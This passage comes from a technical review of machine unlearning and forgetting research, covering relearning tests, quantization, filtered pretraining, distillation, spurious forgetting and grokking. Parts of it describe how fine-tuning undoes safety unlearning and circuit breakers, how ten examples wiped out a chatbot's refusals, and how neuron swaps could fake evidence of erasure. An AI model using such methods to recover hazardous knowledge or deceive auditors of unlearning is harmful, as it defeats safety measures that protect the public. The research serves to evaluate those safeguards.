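Even the noise networks ended about ten points above the control, although repair should have brought them no higher than its level. Some memory of the pictures probably survived, but one run per setting is weak evidence for a gap that size. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, fine-tuning changed forget-set scores from 67.5% to 63.5% for the control, from 85.7% to 93.4% for the SCRUB network, from 74.0% to 78.9% for the noise network, and from 84.4% to 73.9% for the distance-regularized network. Forcing the weights apart again brought the networks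 closer to the control but did not close the gap.

A small distance from the original weights is a useful warning sign that traces remain, but a large distance doesn't prove that they are gone. The two-weight networks (2, 0) and (−2, 0) are a distance of 4 apart, yet they relearn at the same speed. In a larger network, swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the weights but not what the network can do or how fast it learns. A developer could use such swaps to create a large distance without erasing anything. Even without them, distance regularization stopped preventing recovery when Siddiqui and colleagues moved to a network with about twice as many weights and kept the same settings, which they suspect needed adjusting.

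### Recovery by rounding

Knowledge can return to an unlearned language model without any further training. Developers make models smaller and faster through *quantization*, which stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest of a limited set of values. Siddiqui and colleagues cite earlier research in which quantizing unlearned language models brought back knowledge they had supposedly lost. Because this involved no new data, and rounding adds no information about the forget set, the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

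In the image classifiers, by contrast, accuracy on the forget set stayed the same as precision fell, until the networks stopped working at around 8 bits per weight. Most of them then scored 100% on the forgotten airplanes, but only because they classified every picture as an airplane.

Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that the difference is due to size. A language model has so many weights that unlearning needs to change each one only slightly, and rounding can undo a slight change. If the permitted values are 0.01 apart and unlearning has moved each weight by 0.001, about 90% of the weights will round to the same value as before. The other 10% will move by a full 0.01, so rounding doesn't simply cancel the unlearning. The explanation is therefore still a hypothesis, but it fits the other results, since in both cases the networks whose weights had moved least were the easiest to restore. A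 classifier can also pass the quantization test and still fail the relearning test, as the SCRUB network did.

### Controls for fine-tuned language models

Researchers can feasibly train a control that never saw the forget set if the language model learned that set during fine-tuning. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same pretrained model on the retain set only. This is common practice with TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, and recent papers use the control mainly as a target for the unlearned model's outputs.

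Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, used a Llama 2 7B control that never saw the removed data to show that many unlearning methods have the wrong objective. Gradient ascent and similar methods make the correct answers to forget-set questions as improbable as possible. But the control gives those answers a wide range of probabilities, because some are much easier to guess from the retained data than others.

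One question was which book by a fictitious author most clearly reflects his father's work as a radiologist. The control answered fluently with an invented title, *The X-Ray of Shadows*, while a model ruined by unlearning repeated the word "keen". Lu and colleagues scored each response by its log-likelihood under the original model, with lower values for less likely responses. The control's answer scored −1.00 and the repeated word −1.50, so training only to lower this score rewards the gibberish more. Lu and colleagues propose training the model until a classifier no longer attributes its answers to the forget set, a target the control meets.

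*Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also reports scores that show overshooting. Its method changes the entries of each weight matrix together instead of adjusting every weight separately, and the paper applies it to several existing unlearning objectives. The table gives some results for a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model after unlearning a tenth of TOFU. SOAP is one version of the paper's method, and Sophia is an existing method of adjusting the weights. A higher memorization score means that less of the forget set remains in the outputs.

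| Model | Memorization | Privacy | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Control | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| NPO with SOAP | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| RMU with Sophia | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

The RMU model has the best memorization score, but on all three measures it is further from the control than the NPO model is. A higher score than the control's means that unlearning has changed the outputs in some way other than forgetting, since a model cannot forget data more thoroughly than one that never saw it. That change could reveal that unlearning took place.

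The NPO model comes close to the control on all three scores. In a model with three billion parameters, the same combination scored 0.73 overall, and the control scored 0.74. These scores measure outputs, and two models with nearly the same outputs can relearn at very different speeds, as happened with Lee and colleagues' bilingual model. Choi and colleagues report that their updates also reduce recovery under relearning, which is more informative about traces than the output scores are.

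A control of this kind is also limited because it had the same pretraining as the model under test. It can show what a model would be like without training on the fictitious authors, but not without something learned in pretraining.

### Models pretrained on filtered text

For knowledge that comes from pretraining, the control must be a model pretrained without it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several such 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They removed material related to biological weapons, using the WMDP biology questions as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

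The stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialized vocabulary. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small language model to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage, which reduced the share removed from that stage to 4.96%. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

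A model with no knowledge of biology can get 46% of the WMDP biology questions right by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a second test of 1,076 questions, in which they compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer without showing it the options together. The filtered models scored at chance on the second test and showed no apparent decline on subjects other than biology.

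O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers for about 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models protected after training by circuit breaking, with or without an additional defence. In earlier studies, fine-tuning undid such protections within several hundred steps.

The filtered models are only learning something for the first time, not actively defending against it as the word "resist" suggests. The time they take gives a rough idea of how long first learning takes, a figure missing from most relearning tests. If an unlearned model reached a given score after 300 steps and a filtered model needed 10,000 to reach it, savings would be 0.97.

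In a second experiment, similar to fine-tuning image classifiers on the retain set, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles that were not specifically about biology. The filtered models' scores did not change, but the models treated with circuit breaking quickly lost their protection. The articles could not have taught the answers to only one group, so the models treated with circuit breaking must already have had most of that knowledge.

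The filtered models are a less exact control than the retrained image classifiers. They were trained on some of the remaining text more than once to reach 550 billion tokens, and filtering by a list of terms can miss relevant documents and remove harmless ones. If an unlearned model relearns faster than a filtered one, part of the reason may therefore be that it retains general biology that the filter removed, rather than the particular facts. This objection applies less to a comparison after training on Wikipedia, since general biology alone would not supply the answers without further training on the subject.

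O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false information and added the results to the final stage of pretraining. They expected this to make the models even more ignorant, but it often raised the filtered models' scores, even though the false papers could not have taught correct answers. They suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit shortcuts in the questions. A researcher who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily have taken it for returning knowledge, which only a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge can rule out.

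Filtering training data works much less well for behaviour than for facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested another project's models, which had been trained on text without toxic material, and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. They suggest that toxic behaviour doesn't require precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts come from a small number of documents. A control that never saw the removed data can therefore learn some behaviours about as fast as a model that once had them, and comparing the two then has little power to detect a trace.

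The filtered models never learned the facts but could still use them, answering many of the questions correctly when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Models that had learned the facts and were then treated with circuit breaking did not answer many correctly even with the passage, because that method interferes with how a model processes the subject. They therefore look less capable than the filtered models on such a test.

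### Copying the behaviour into new weights

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce another's outputs. It copies behaviour without copying weights, so it can help distinguish a trace that shows in the outputs from one that exists only in the weights. If an unlearned model relearns the removed data quickly but a student distilled from it, starting from random weights, does not, the trace was in the weights.

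For the teacher in their bilingual experiment, Lee and colleagues used a control model that had never been trained on the removed data. They repeated the experiment with arithmetic, using 300-million-parameter models that had learned either all four operations or only addition and subtraction, and got the same result. A developer who already had such a control would not need to unlearn anything, so they also used teachers that had been through ordinary unlearning.

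One of their methods, maximizing entropy, trains the model to assign equal probability to every possible next token in forget-set text. Before the model unlearned Korean, its uncertainty about the next Korean token was equivalent to choosing among 32 equally likely tokens. Afterwards, it was equivalent to choosing among about 238,000. For English, the number rose only from 139 to 147. In the arithmetic models, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 1.3% on multiplication and division, and from 87.5% to 79.5% on addition and subtraction.

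The student then trained on the same text as the original model, for the same number of steps, but with the unlearned model's predictions as its targets. The text included a billion tokens of Korean, from which the student learned only that any token might come next. This training takes about as much computing as pretraining, but it does not require finding and labeling all the Korean in the data. The unlearning step used labels for less than 0.01% of the data.

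Lee and colleagues tested the results by fine-tuning the models for 500 steps on the removed material, which came to about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million tokens of arithmetic and English. They tried ten learning rates and, at each point, used the result from whichever rate had recovered the most. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some learned at nearly the same rate as the control.

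The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic. The RMU teacher scored only about 62% on addition and subtraction, and it still got nearly 7% of the multiplication and division problems right. Lee and colleagues think the quality of the teacher limits the student. This makes sense because distillation removes only what the teacher's outputs do not express, so the student is also trained on any multiplication the teacher still does correctly.

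The results from the student networks support the idea that most of the trace is in the weights and does not show in the outputs. They also suggest that the trace isn't an unavoidable by-product of the retained skills, since the students regained those skills without it.

Starting again from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues tried damaging the old weights only partly. Their method, called UNDO, starts the student at

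(1 − α)θ + αβ*N*,

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, *N* is random noise of the kind used to initialize a network, β sets the amount of noise, and α sets how much of the old weights to give up. The student then learns from the unlearned model until it has recovered at least 95% of the teacher's performance on retained material, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

Recovery became slower as α increased. An α of 0.2 noticeably slowed recovery for Korean, but arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At the strongest settings, the students resisted relearning as well as the control did, and producing them took 60 to 80% of the compute that retraining would take.

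The amount of noise had much less effect than α, and shrinking the weights with no noise at all also worked. The two-weight network suggests why. With α = 0.6 and no noise, (2, 0) becomes (0.8, 0). After one step towards *y* = *x*, the product *ab* is 0.064 instead of 0.4, so shrinking the leftover weight by 60% cuts the first step's progress by 84%. The shrinking would slow the learning of any other slope just as much, so a damaged student has to recover its general abilities before its relearning speed can be compared fairly with the control's.

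*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a similar treatment that mixes the weights with random initial weights repeatedly instead of once. If each round kept 90% of the current weights, about 12% of the original weights would remain after 20 rounds. With enough rounds, the network becomes statistically similar to an untrained one and loses useful knowledge as well as the trace, unless other training preserves that knowledge.

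Lee and colleagues also applied UNDO to an existing language model, Gemma 2 2B, to remove hazardous knowledge. They shrank its weights by a quarter and used text amounting to only 0.015% of its original training data for the distillation. The removed knowledge came back more slowly in every configuration tested. However, the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues attributed this to too little distillation. They had no version of Gemma trained without the hazardous material, so the experiment shows an improvement over ordinary unlearning but not how far the model remained from one that never saw that material.

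## Forgetting caused by later training on other material

Training on new material can also overwrite knowledge that a network needs for an old task, even when nobody is trying to remove it. Researchers call a dramatic drop in performance from this *catastrophic forgetting*. The calculation for linear networks does not apply to deep ones, so only experiments can show how much of the old task they retain.

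### Savings after ordinary forgetting

In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, Davidson and Mozer (2019) measured savings in an image network that learned to answer ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contains a red object. Each stage of training introduced one new question. Half of the training examples were for the new question and half were for the old ones, and the stage ended when the network answered all the questions introduced so far with 95% accuracy on pictures it had not seen before.

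Retraining the network to 95% accuracy on an old question took fewer examples than the original training had, and the number fell further with each stage. The exception was the first question, which took no fewer examples to relearn when the second was introduced. Those two questions barely interfered with each other when they concerned different properties, such as colour and shape. Davidson and Mozer also made copies of the network and trained them on the newest question alone. The more often the original network had been trained on an old question, the more slowly its copy forgot it.

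These savings are not clear evidence that the network remembered particular questions. From the third question on, it also learned each new question faster than the one before, and Davidson and Mozer attribute most of the effects between tasks to learning how to process images in general. The old complaint about Ebbinghaus's method, that savings can reflect general learning rather than memory of specific material, therefore applies here too.

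Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, designed an experiment to exclude such general improvement. It used a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and invented facts, for instance that the element of something called Myrorak is zoridium. Copies of the model went through one of three kinds of training for each fact:

- In the "learned" condition, the model read that Myrorak's element is zoridium.
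- In the "control" condition, it read about Myrorak and about zoridium equally often, but never that they belong together.
- In the "wrong" condition, it read that Myrorak's element is queltrium.

Every fact took each role in some copy of the model. All the copies then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 other facts. After 100 steps, Zhou taught each copy the correct fact and measured the odds it assigned to the right answer among eight options.

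Over the first 16 updates, the log-odds rose by an average of 0.177 more in the learned condition than in the control condition, so the odds grew by an extra factor of about 1.19. The wrong condition had no advantage over the control (−0.002), so practice at answering questions about Myrorak's element does not seem to explain the result. A model that had never seen a fact needed 3.7 to 4 updates to give the right answer a probability of 90%. Having learned the fact before reduced this by about 0.69 of an update, or 18%.

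The 18% partly reflects a higher starting level in the learned condition, because the facts were only partly forgotten. After 100 steps, the odds of the right answer were still about 1.5 times as high in that condition as in the control. The figure of 0.177 is measured relative to each copy's starting level, and it stayed positive when Zhou adjusted statistically for the remaining difference. The only training that nearly eliminated the difference between the two conditions also ruined the model, so the experiment cannot show how large savings are for a fact that has disappeared completely from the outputs.

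Zhou had planned to compare the conditions at a point where their answers matched, defined as a distance of at most 0.03 between their probability distributions. But two copies with the same history but different random seeds were 0.040 apart, so even they would not have counted as matching.

In the experiment, the advantage of the learned condition was smallest after 75 to 125 steps and then grew again, although the stream never repeated the old facts. One would not expect this increase from ordinary forgetting.

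### Spurious forgetting

Some researchers had already doubted that the knowledge was gone, because performance dropped so suddenly. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a language model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

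They then fine-tuned each saved version of the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for versions from the first 150 steps, and to 96% even for the final version. As with Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays, the answers must have come from what was already in the weights.

Zheng and colleagues call this *spurious forgetting*. They think the model had lost "task alignment", its ability to apply what it knows to a task, but little of the knowledge. The first 150 steps changed the weights along much the same directions as the original training on questions had, which suggests that these steps were undoing that training. Later steps moved the weights in quite different directions, particularly in the layers nearest the input. Freezing those layers during the new training raised the final accuracy on old questions from 11% to 44%,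 while mixing in a fifth of the old data raised it to 77%.

A chatbot's refusals showed a similar pattern. Training a Llama 2 model on ten examples that assigned it an obedient identity reduced its safety score from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99%. Like other reversals of safety training, this result is weaker evidence of a surviving trace than recovered facts are.

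Task alignment describes what the model lost but doesn't explain how. The old and new questions had the same form, so it is odd that training on the new ones ruined performance on the old ones.

### A collapse that partly reverses itself

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, based on a case where the old facts come back without any reminder. They trained a small transformer on two sets of biographies, A and B, each describing 2,000 invented people. Every person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. For each attribute, they randomly split the possible answers in half, using one half for the people in A and the other for the people in B. Once the network recalled every fact, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people and never showed it the old ones again.

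When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. When the answers came only from B's half, recall of B barely changed at first, but recall of A fell to 12% within about 50 steps. Recall of A partly recovered as the network learned the new facts, then declined again to 29% after 1,200 steps. In a version of the network with the additional layers found in most language models, recall of A fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and then declined to about 75%.

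The network could not have relearned A from biographies of other people, so whatever knowledge of A came back had been in the weights throughout the collapse. At the lowest point, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in A's half for 86% of the facts. Each half contained at least 60 answers, so chance cannot explain this.

### Why the old facts move together

To find the cause, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler network that goes through the same three phases. It stores each fact as a pair, a *key* that represents the question and a *value* that is the answer. The key of fact *i* is the vector

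*kᵢ* = √α · *μ* + √(1 − α) · *eᵢ*,

where *μ* is the same for all facts, *eᵢ* is a random vector that belongs to one fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. In a language model, the shared part might correspond to the wording that all questions about employers have in common. The network multiplies the key by a weight matrix to get a hidden state *h*, rescales *h* to a fixed length, and uses a second matrix to score every possible answer.

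Training on a new fact *b* moves its own hidden state against δ*_b*, the gradient of its loss. The same change in the weights also moves the hidden state of an old fact *a*, in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap comes almost entirely from the shared part and is close to α for every pair. Averaged over the new facts, each old hidden state therefore moves at the rate

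ḣ = −α · δ̄,

where δ̄ is the mean of the new facts' gradients. The formula contains nothing specific to the old fact, so all the old states move in the same direction at the same speed.

Before fine-tuning, the network spreads its predictions about new people over both halves of the answers. If all the correct answers are in B's half, the gradients from the new facts add up to a large shift towards that half, but they mostly cancel if the correct answers come from both halves.

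Suppose the correct answer for an old fact in A scores 8, the next best answer in A's half scores 4, and the best answer in B's half scores 3. If a shift adds 6 to every score in B's half, the network gives B's best answer, which is wrong but now scores 9. The correct answer still leads the others in A's half by at least 4 points. The network can no longer produce the fact, but the shift has not changed the differences that distinguish it from other facts in A.

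### Why the shift shrinks again

The recovery depends on *normalization*, the step that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. In a simple example with a fixed length of 1, a hidden state has two numbers. The first is the part that all facts share, and the second is the part that identifies one fact. A shift of 3 in the shared part turns (0, 1) into (3, 1), which normalization rescales to (0.95, 0.32), shrinking the individual part by about two thirds. If the shift later falls to 0.5, the rescaled state is (0.45, 0.89), and the individual part regains most of its original size.

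The same happens to the new facts, and they determine whether the shift grows or shrinks. For a shift of size *s*, Palit and colleagues derive approximately

d*s*/d*t* = α√*d* · σ(σγ_sh − *s*γ_ind) / (*s*² + σ²)^(3/2),

where *d* is the number of dimensions and σ is the size of the individual part. The quantity γ_sh measures how strongly the shared direction favours the new facts' correct answers over the network's current guesses, and γ_ind measures the same for their individual parts. Everything outside the inner brackets is positive, so the sign of σγ_sh − *s*γ_ind decides the direction.

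At first the individual parts of the new facts point to wrong answers. This makes γ_ind negative, and the shift grows because masking those wrong answers reduces the loss. γ_sh soon drops to about zero, since the shared direction can pick out the right half of the answers but not the right answer within it. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, γ_ind becomes positive. The shift is now masking correct answers, so training reduces it, for the old facts as well as the new. Without normalization the equation is only d*s*/d*t* = αγ_sh, which has no term that reduces the shift, and recall of A never recovers in the simple network.

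The collapse comes before the recovery because the model learns individual facts more slowly than what they have in common. The part the new facts share enters every hidden state with weight α, while a single fact's own gradient enters its hidden state with weight 1/N, where N is the number of new facts. With 128 new facts and α = 0.5, the shared part has 64 times the weight.

Recovery is incomplete because the force that shrinks the shift fades as the errors on the new facts disappear, and because the matrix that scores the answers keeps some of its bias towards B's half. The random parts of the keys also overlap slightly, so every new fact moves each old state a little in a direction of its own. Nothing in the equations reverses these movements, and they accumulate into the slow decline at the end. When the simple network got a fact from A wrong, it was twice as likely to give the answer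 to the new fact with the most similar key as the answer to a random new fact.

### Removing the shift

If this explanation is right, removing the shift should bring the old facts back. In the transformer, Palit and colleagues calculated how fine-tuning had changed the scores of all answers, averaged this change over the A facts about each attribute, and subtracted the average. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. Keeping only the average change produced a shallower collapse and a recovery. The subtraction is the same for every person in A, so it could not have supplied anyone's birthplace or employer.

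Another test edits the weights directly. Any change to a weight matrix is a sum of pieces, each of which turns one input direction into one output direction. The largest piece should consist mostly of the change that all the new facts produce together. Removing that piece from the change in every weight matrix of the transformer's layers raised recall of A at its lowest point from 12% to 57%, and from 54% to 100% in the version with additional layers. Removing a random piece of the same size had no effect.

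They repeated this test on OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on real text. They tracked 422 facts, 87% of which the model recalled before fine-tuning, and then fine-tuned it on new facts whose answers did not overlap with the old ones. One set of new facts gave 250 invented people random employers, cities, citizenships and languages. The other gave the manufacturers of real products, facts the model had not already learned. The table shows the percentage of facts recalled, with and without the largest piece of each weight change.

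| New facts | Steps | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, piece removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, piece removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Removing the piece also made the model lose some of the new facts, but it did more than return the model to an earlier point in training. Palit and colleagues compared edited and ordinary models that recalled equally many new facts. When both recalled 34% of the new facts about products, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the ordinary one 73%.

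With invented people, recall of the old facts fell, recovered slightly and then declined again. With real products, recall only declined, as it would if individual facts were being steadily lost, yet the edit restored most of it. The shape of a forgetting curve is therefore a poor guide to whether the facts are still there. Palit and colleagues think the shift lasted because the kind of product is a clue to its maker, as a car model is to a car company. In their explanation, the shared direction kept helping the network choose among the new answers, so training did not reduce it. But the two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and the team tested only one pretrained model, OLMo 2.

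Even a rise in recall needs careful interpretation. In the first 30 steps of fine-tuning, recall of the old facts rose from 87% to about 93%. For every newly recalled fact, the model had already preferred the correct answer to the other possible answers, but had continued the sentence with something that was not an answer. Fine-tuning on plain statements of fact made it more likely to give an answer.

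### When the effect disappears

The collapse happens only when the keys have a shared part and the new answers are concentrated in one region. In the simple network, reducing α slowed the collapse until only gradual forgetting was left. The collapse also depends on the number of new facts and the learning rate. In the transformer with additional layers, recall of A stayed above 90% with 125 or 250 new people instead of 500, and it dipped only slightly when the learning rate was halved.

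The recovery also needs normalization, which all standard transformers have, and new facts that the network has to learn one by one. Its timing depends on how many of those facts the network has learned, rather than on the number of training steps. With different learning rates and batch sizes, the lowest point came anywhere from step 34 to step 100, but the network always recalled between 36% and 44% of the new facts at that point.

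Ordinary fine-tuning data may often only partly meet these conditions. Palit and colleagues deliberately concentrated the answers, and they expect the recovery to be weaker on real data, although the collapse may be more general. They suggest that the shift towards new answers may be one form of the lost task alignment that Zheng and colleagues described.

### Recovering a document before seeing it again

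Training on other material can also restore old knowledge when the material repeats in a fixed order. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model on 100 news articles, one at a time, with ten steps on each. They went through the articles five times in the same order. From the second pass on, the loss on the first article rose as the model trained on others, peaked around the sixtieth article, and then fell. By the time the first article came up again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten.

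Yang and colleagues call this *anticipatory recovery*. They measure how much the loss falls between its peak and just before the article returns, then divide that by how much it rose between the end of training on the article and the peak. If the loss goes from 1.0 up to 2.0 and back down to 1.4, the score is 0.6. The articles had no systematic overlap and the model never saw two of them together, so it could not have learned the first article from the later ones. When the order changed on every pass, the loss kept rising until the article returned.

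The likely reason is that neighbouring articles come to share a region of the weights. In a simplified version of the experiment, Yang and colleagues gave a network some weights that adapt fully to each task and others that change slowly. When a task begins, the fast weights still fit the previous task, and the slow weights change in a way that brings the two solutions closer together. After many passes, the solutions form a ring in the order of training, so moving round the ring brings the network near the next task's solution before training on that task begins. The language model's weights followed a similar path, a spiral with one turn per pass. Training on an article also helped the articles just before it about as much as those just after it, which fits an explanation based on similarity between neighbours better than one in which the model predicts the next article.

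The effect was much stronger in models with 410 million parameters than in those with 160 million, and it also appeared more weakly in models without pretraining. The simplified network does not explain why the effect is stronger in language models than in image classifiers. Siddiqui and colleagues likened the effect to the return of their unlearned pictures, but did not show that the two have the same cause.

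Anticipatory recovery depends on repetition. The network had already trained on the articles in the same order, and that order had left a trace in its weights. In contrast, the network recovered the A biographies while training on people it had never seen before.

### Lost access and lost facts

The experiments suggest a practical way to tell whether a network has lost old facts or has only lost access to them, which is reversible. If later training changed all the old facts in the same way, a single correction that contains no information about any particular fact will restore them. The network has to relearn the facts, at least in part, if training changed each one differently, because no common correction can then restore them.

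In Palit and colleagues' simple network, protecting access to the old facts did little to preserve the facts themselves. When they repeated 16 of the 128 old facts throughout the new training, recall of the others at its lowest point was 50% instead of 17%, because training on the repeated facts opposed the shift. By the end of training, recall was only slightly higher, at 62% instead of 54%. Blocking the shift at every step prevented the collapse, but the network ended up recalling 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% without the intervention.

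A fact may remain in the weights even when a correction fails to recover it. In the attention-only transformer, removing the largest piece of each weight change undid only about a quarter of the shift at the lowest point, so some of the facts that stayed missing were probably still hidden. A fact the network can't produce after any common correction may also be quicker to relearn than one it never knew. Zhou's design could test this on the facts lost in the slow decline, since it compares each fact with a matched one the model never learned.

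Subtracting the shift requires the weights from before the later training, which outsiders rarely have. Zheng and colleagues' test requires only permission to fine-tune the model and a set of independent old facts.

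## What remains of memorization after grokking

A network can also switch from memorized answers to a general rule while its training data stays the same, as happens in grokking. Both solutions get the training examples right, so researchers can't tell from the network's answers to those examples whether the memorized solution is still in the weights. They mostly study this in networks trained on simple arithmetic, because they know what the rule looks like inside such a network and can examine whatever else is there.

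### Adding numbers on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. It receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 epochs, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

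The researchers then worked out the rule from the weights. The network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. Its score for a possible answer *c* is approximately a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

one for each of five *key frequencies* *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, but one frequency alone leaves close rivals. With *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still gets 0.998. With *k* = 35 it gets −0.990, so adding the two terms clearly favours the right answer.

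### Measuring the change before it shows

The scores for any one answer fill a grid of 113 by 113 pairs, and a Fourier transform rewrites it as a sum of 12,769 waves. The rule uses only about 40 of them. Memorized answers follow no pattern, so they should be spread over nearly all the waves. If the spread is even, removing those 40 waves removes the whole rule but only about 0.3% of the memorized answers.

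Nanda and colleagues use this difference to define two measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when they keep only the key frequencies in the outputs, and it measures how well the rule works alone. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples after they remove the key frequencies. If excluded loss is low, the network can still answer those examples from memory.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on training pairs | Loss on other pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
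| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low and flat | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The ordinary losses hardly changed for 8,000 epochs while the network was replacing one solution with another. Anyone who tested its answers at epoch 5,000 would have concluded that it had only memorized. The rise in excluded loss shows that the network could do less and less from memory alone. The weights also shrank during this phase, and more sharply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay was driving both phases. In an otherwise similar run without weight decay, the network never learned the rule and its excluded loss did not rise.

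Excluded loss can miss a weak remnant of memorization, because memorized answers could survive too faintly to produce correct outputs on their own. Removing everything except the key frequencies is a more sensitive check. If the network then performs better, something other than the rule was interfering.

### A small leftover

Keeping only the key frequencies cut the finished network's loss by 70%, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸, and in four other runs the loss fell by 70 to 74%. The effect on behaviour was tiny. The typical probability of a right answer rose from about 0.99999976 to 0.99999993, so no ordinary test would have revealed what remained at the other frequencies.

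The leftover is less clearly a memory. With the settings in this experiment, weight decay multiplies each weight by 0.999 at every step. The network trained for another 26,000 epochs after cleanup, long enough to shrink anything that training did not renew to about 5 × 10⁻¹² of its size. Training must therefore have kept renewing the leftover. It could be a little memorization that still reduces the loss on the training examples, or a by-product of neurons that carry out the rule imperfectly. Neither would be a trace of earlier training in the strict sense, since a network with a different past could end up with the same leftover.

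Comparing grokked networks with networks that never memorized would help show whether memorization leaves a trace. Nanda and colleagues trained networks on different shares of the pairs, and those trained on 60% or more learned the rule at once. For each network, they report how much of the variation in its scores the cosines explain. They present these figures as evidence that all the networks use the same rule, but the figures also allow a rough comparison between the networks that memorized first and those that didn't.

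| Share of pairs in training | When the network learned the rule | Variation explained by the cosines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | After a delay | 95% |
| 40% | After a delay | 94.9% |
| 50% | After a delay | 91.2% |
| 60% | At once | 96.4% |
| 70% | At once | 99.0% |
| 80% | At once | 63.9% |
| 90% | At once | 98.6% |

Three of the four networks that learned the rule at once have less unexplained variation than any that grokked, as expected if memorization left a trace in the grokked networks. But the fourth, trained on 80% of the data, has far more than any other network. The comparison can't show whether memorization left a trace, because there is only one network for each share of the data and the networks were trained on different amounts.

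### Why the rule wins

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change to a difference in efficiency. An *efficient* solution produces high scores for the right answers with small weights, and weight decay favours such solutions. The rule needs weights of the same size however many training examples there are, while memorizing needs larger weights with each added example. Above a *critical dataset size*, the rule is therefore more efficient. Networks memorize first because they learn the rule more slowly, and they change over later because the rule is more efficient.

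To check this, they trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorize, and others on so many pairs that the rule produced nearly all of their output. Larger datasets required larger weights for the same scores in the first group, but dataset size made no difference in the second.

The theory also covers what remains of memorization. In a simplified model, Varma and colleagues assume that multiplying a solution's weights by *m* multiplies its scores by *m*^κ. A score of *s* then has a weight-decay penalty of *P*²·*s*^(2/κ), where *P* is the size of the weights needed for a score of 1. Suppose *P* is 1 for the rule and 2 for memorization, and the right answer needs a total score of 9.

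With κ = 1.2, getting all 9 from the rule incurs a penalty of 9^(5/3), or about 38.9. Getting 8 from the rule and 1 from memorization incurs a penalty of 8^(5/3) + 4, or 36, so the network with the lowest penalty keeps some memorization permanently. With κ = 3, the penalty is about 4.3 for the rule alone and 8 for the mixture, so the network with the lowest penalty keeps no memorization. Varma and colleagues prove that both outcomes are possible in their model. They also trained 200 networks on datasets slightly above the estimated critical size. At least six clearly ended with middling accuracy on new pairs, which they interpret as a mixture of the two solutions.

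This may explain why some memorization remained despite weight decay. It also means that an examiner can't assume that all memorization in a trained network is left over from an earlier phase of training.

### Ungrokking

If the dataset shrinks below the critical size, memorization becomes more efficient than the general rule. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network would then return to memorizing, which they call *ungrokking*. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until the networks answered every one correctly, then continued training on small subsets (390 to 1,494 pairs in one set of runs). With the smallest subsets, accuracy on the other pairs fell to almost zero while accuracy on the subset stayed perfect. As the theory predicts, the fall was abrupt around a certain dataset size, and the strength of weight decay did not affect that size. Catastrophic forgetting usually involves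 new examples, but these networks lost the rule just because some of the old ones were removed.

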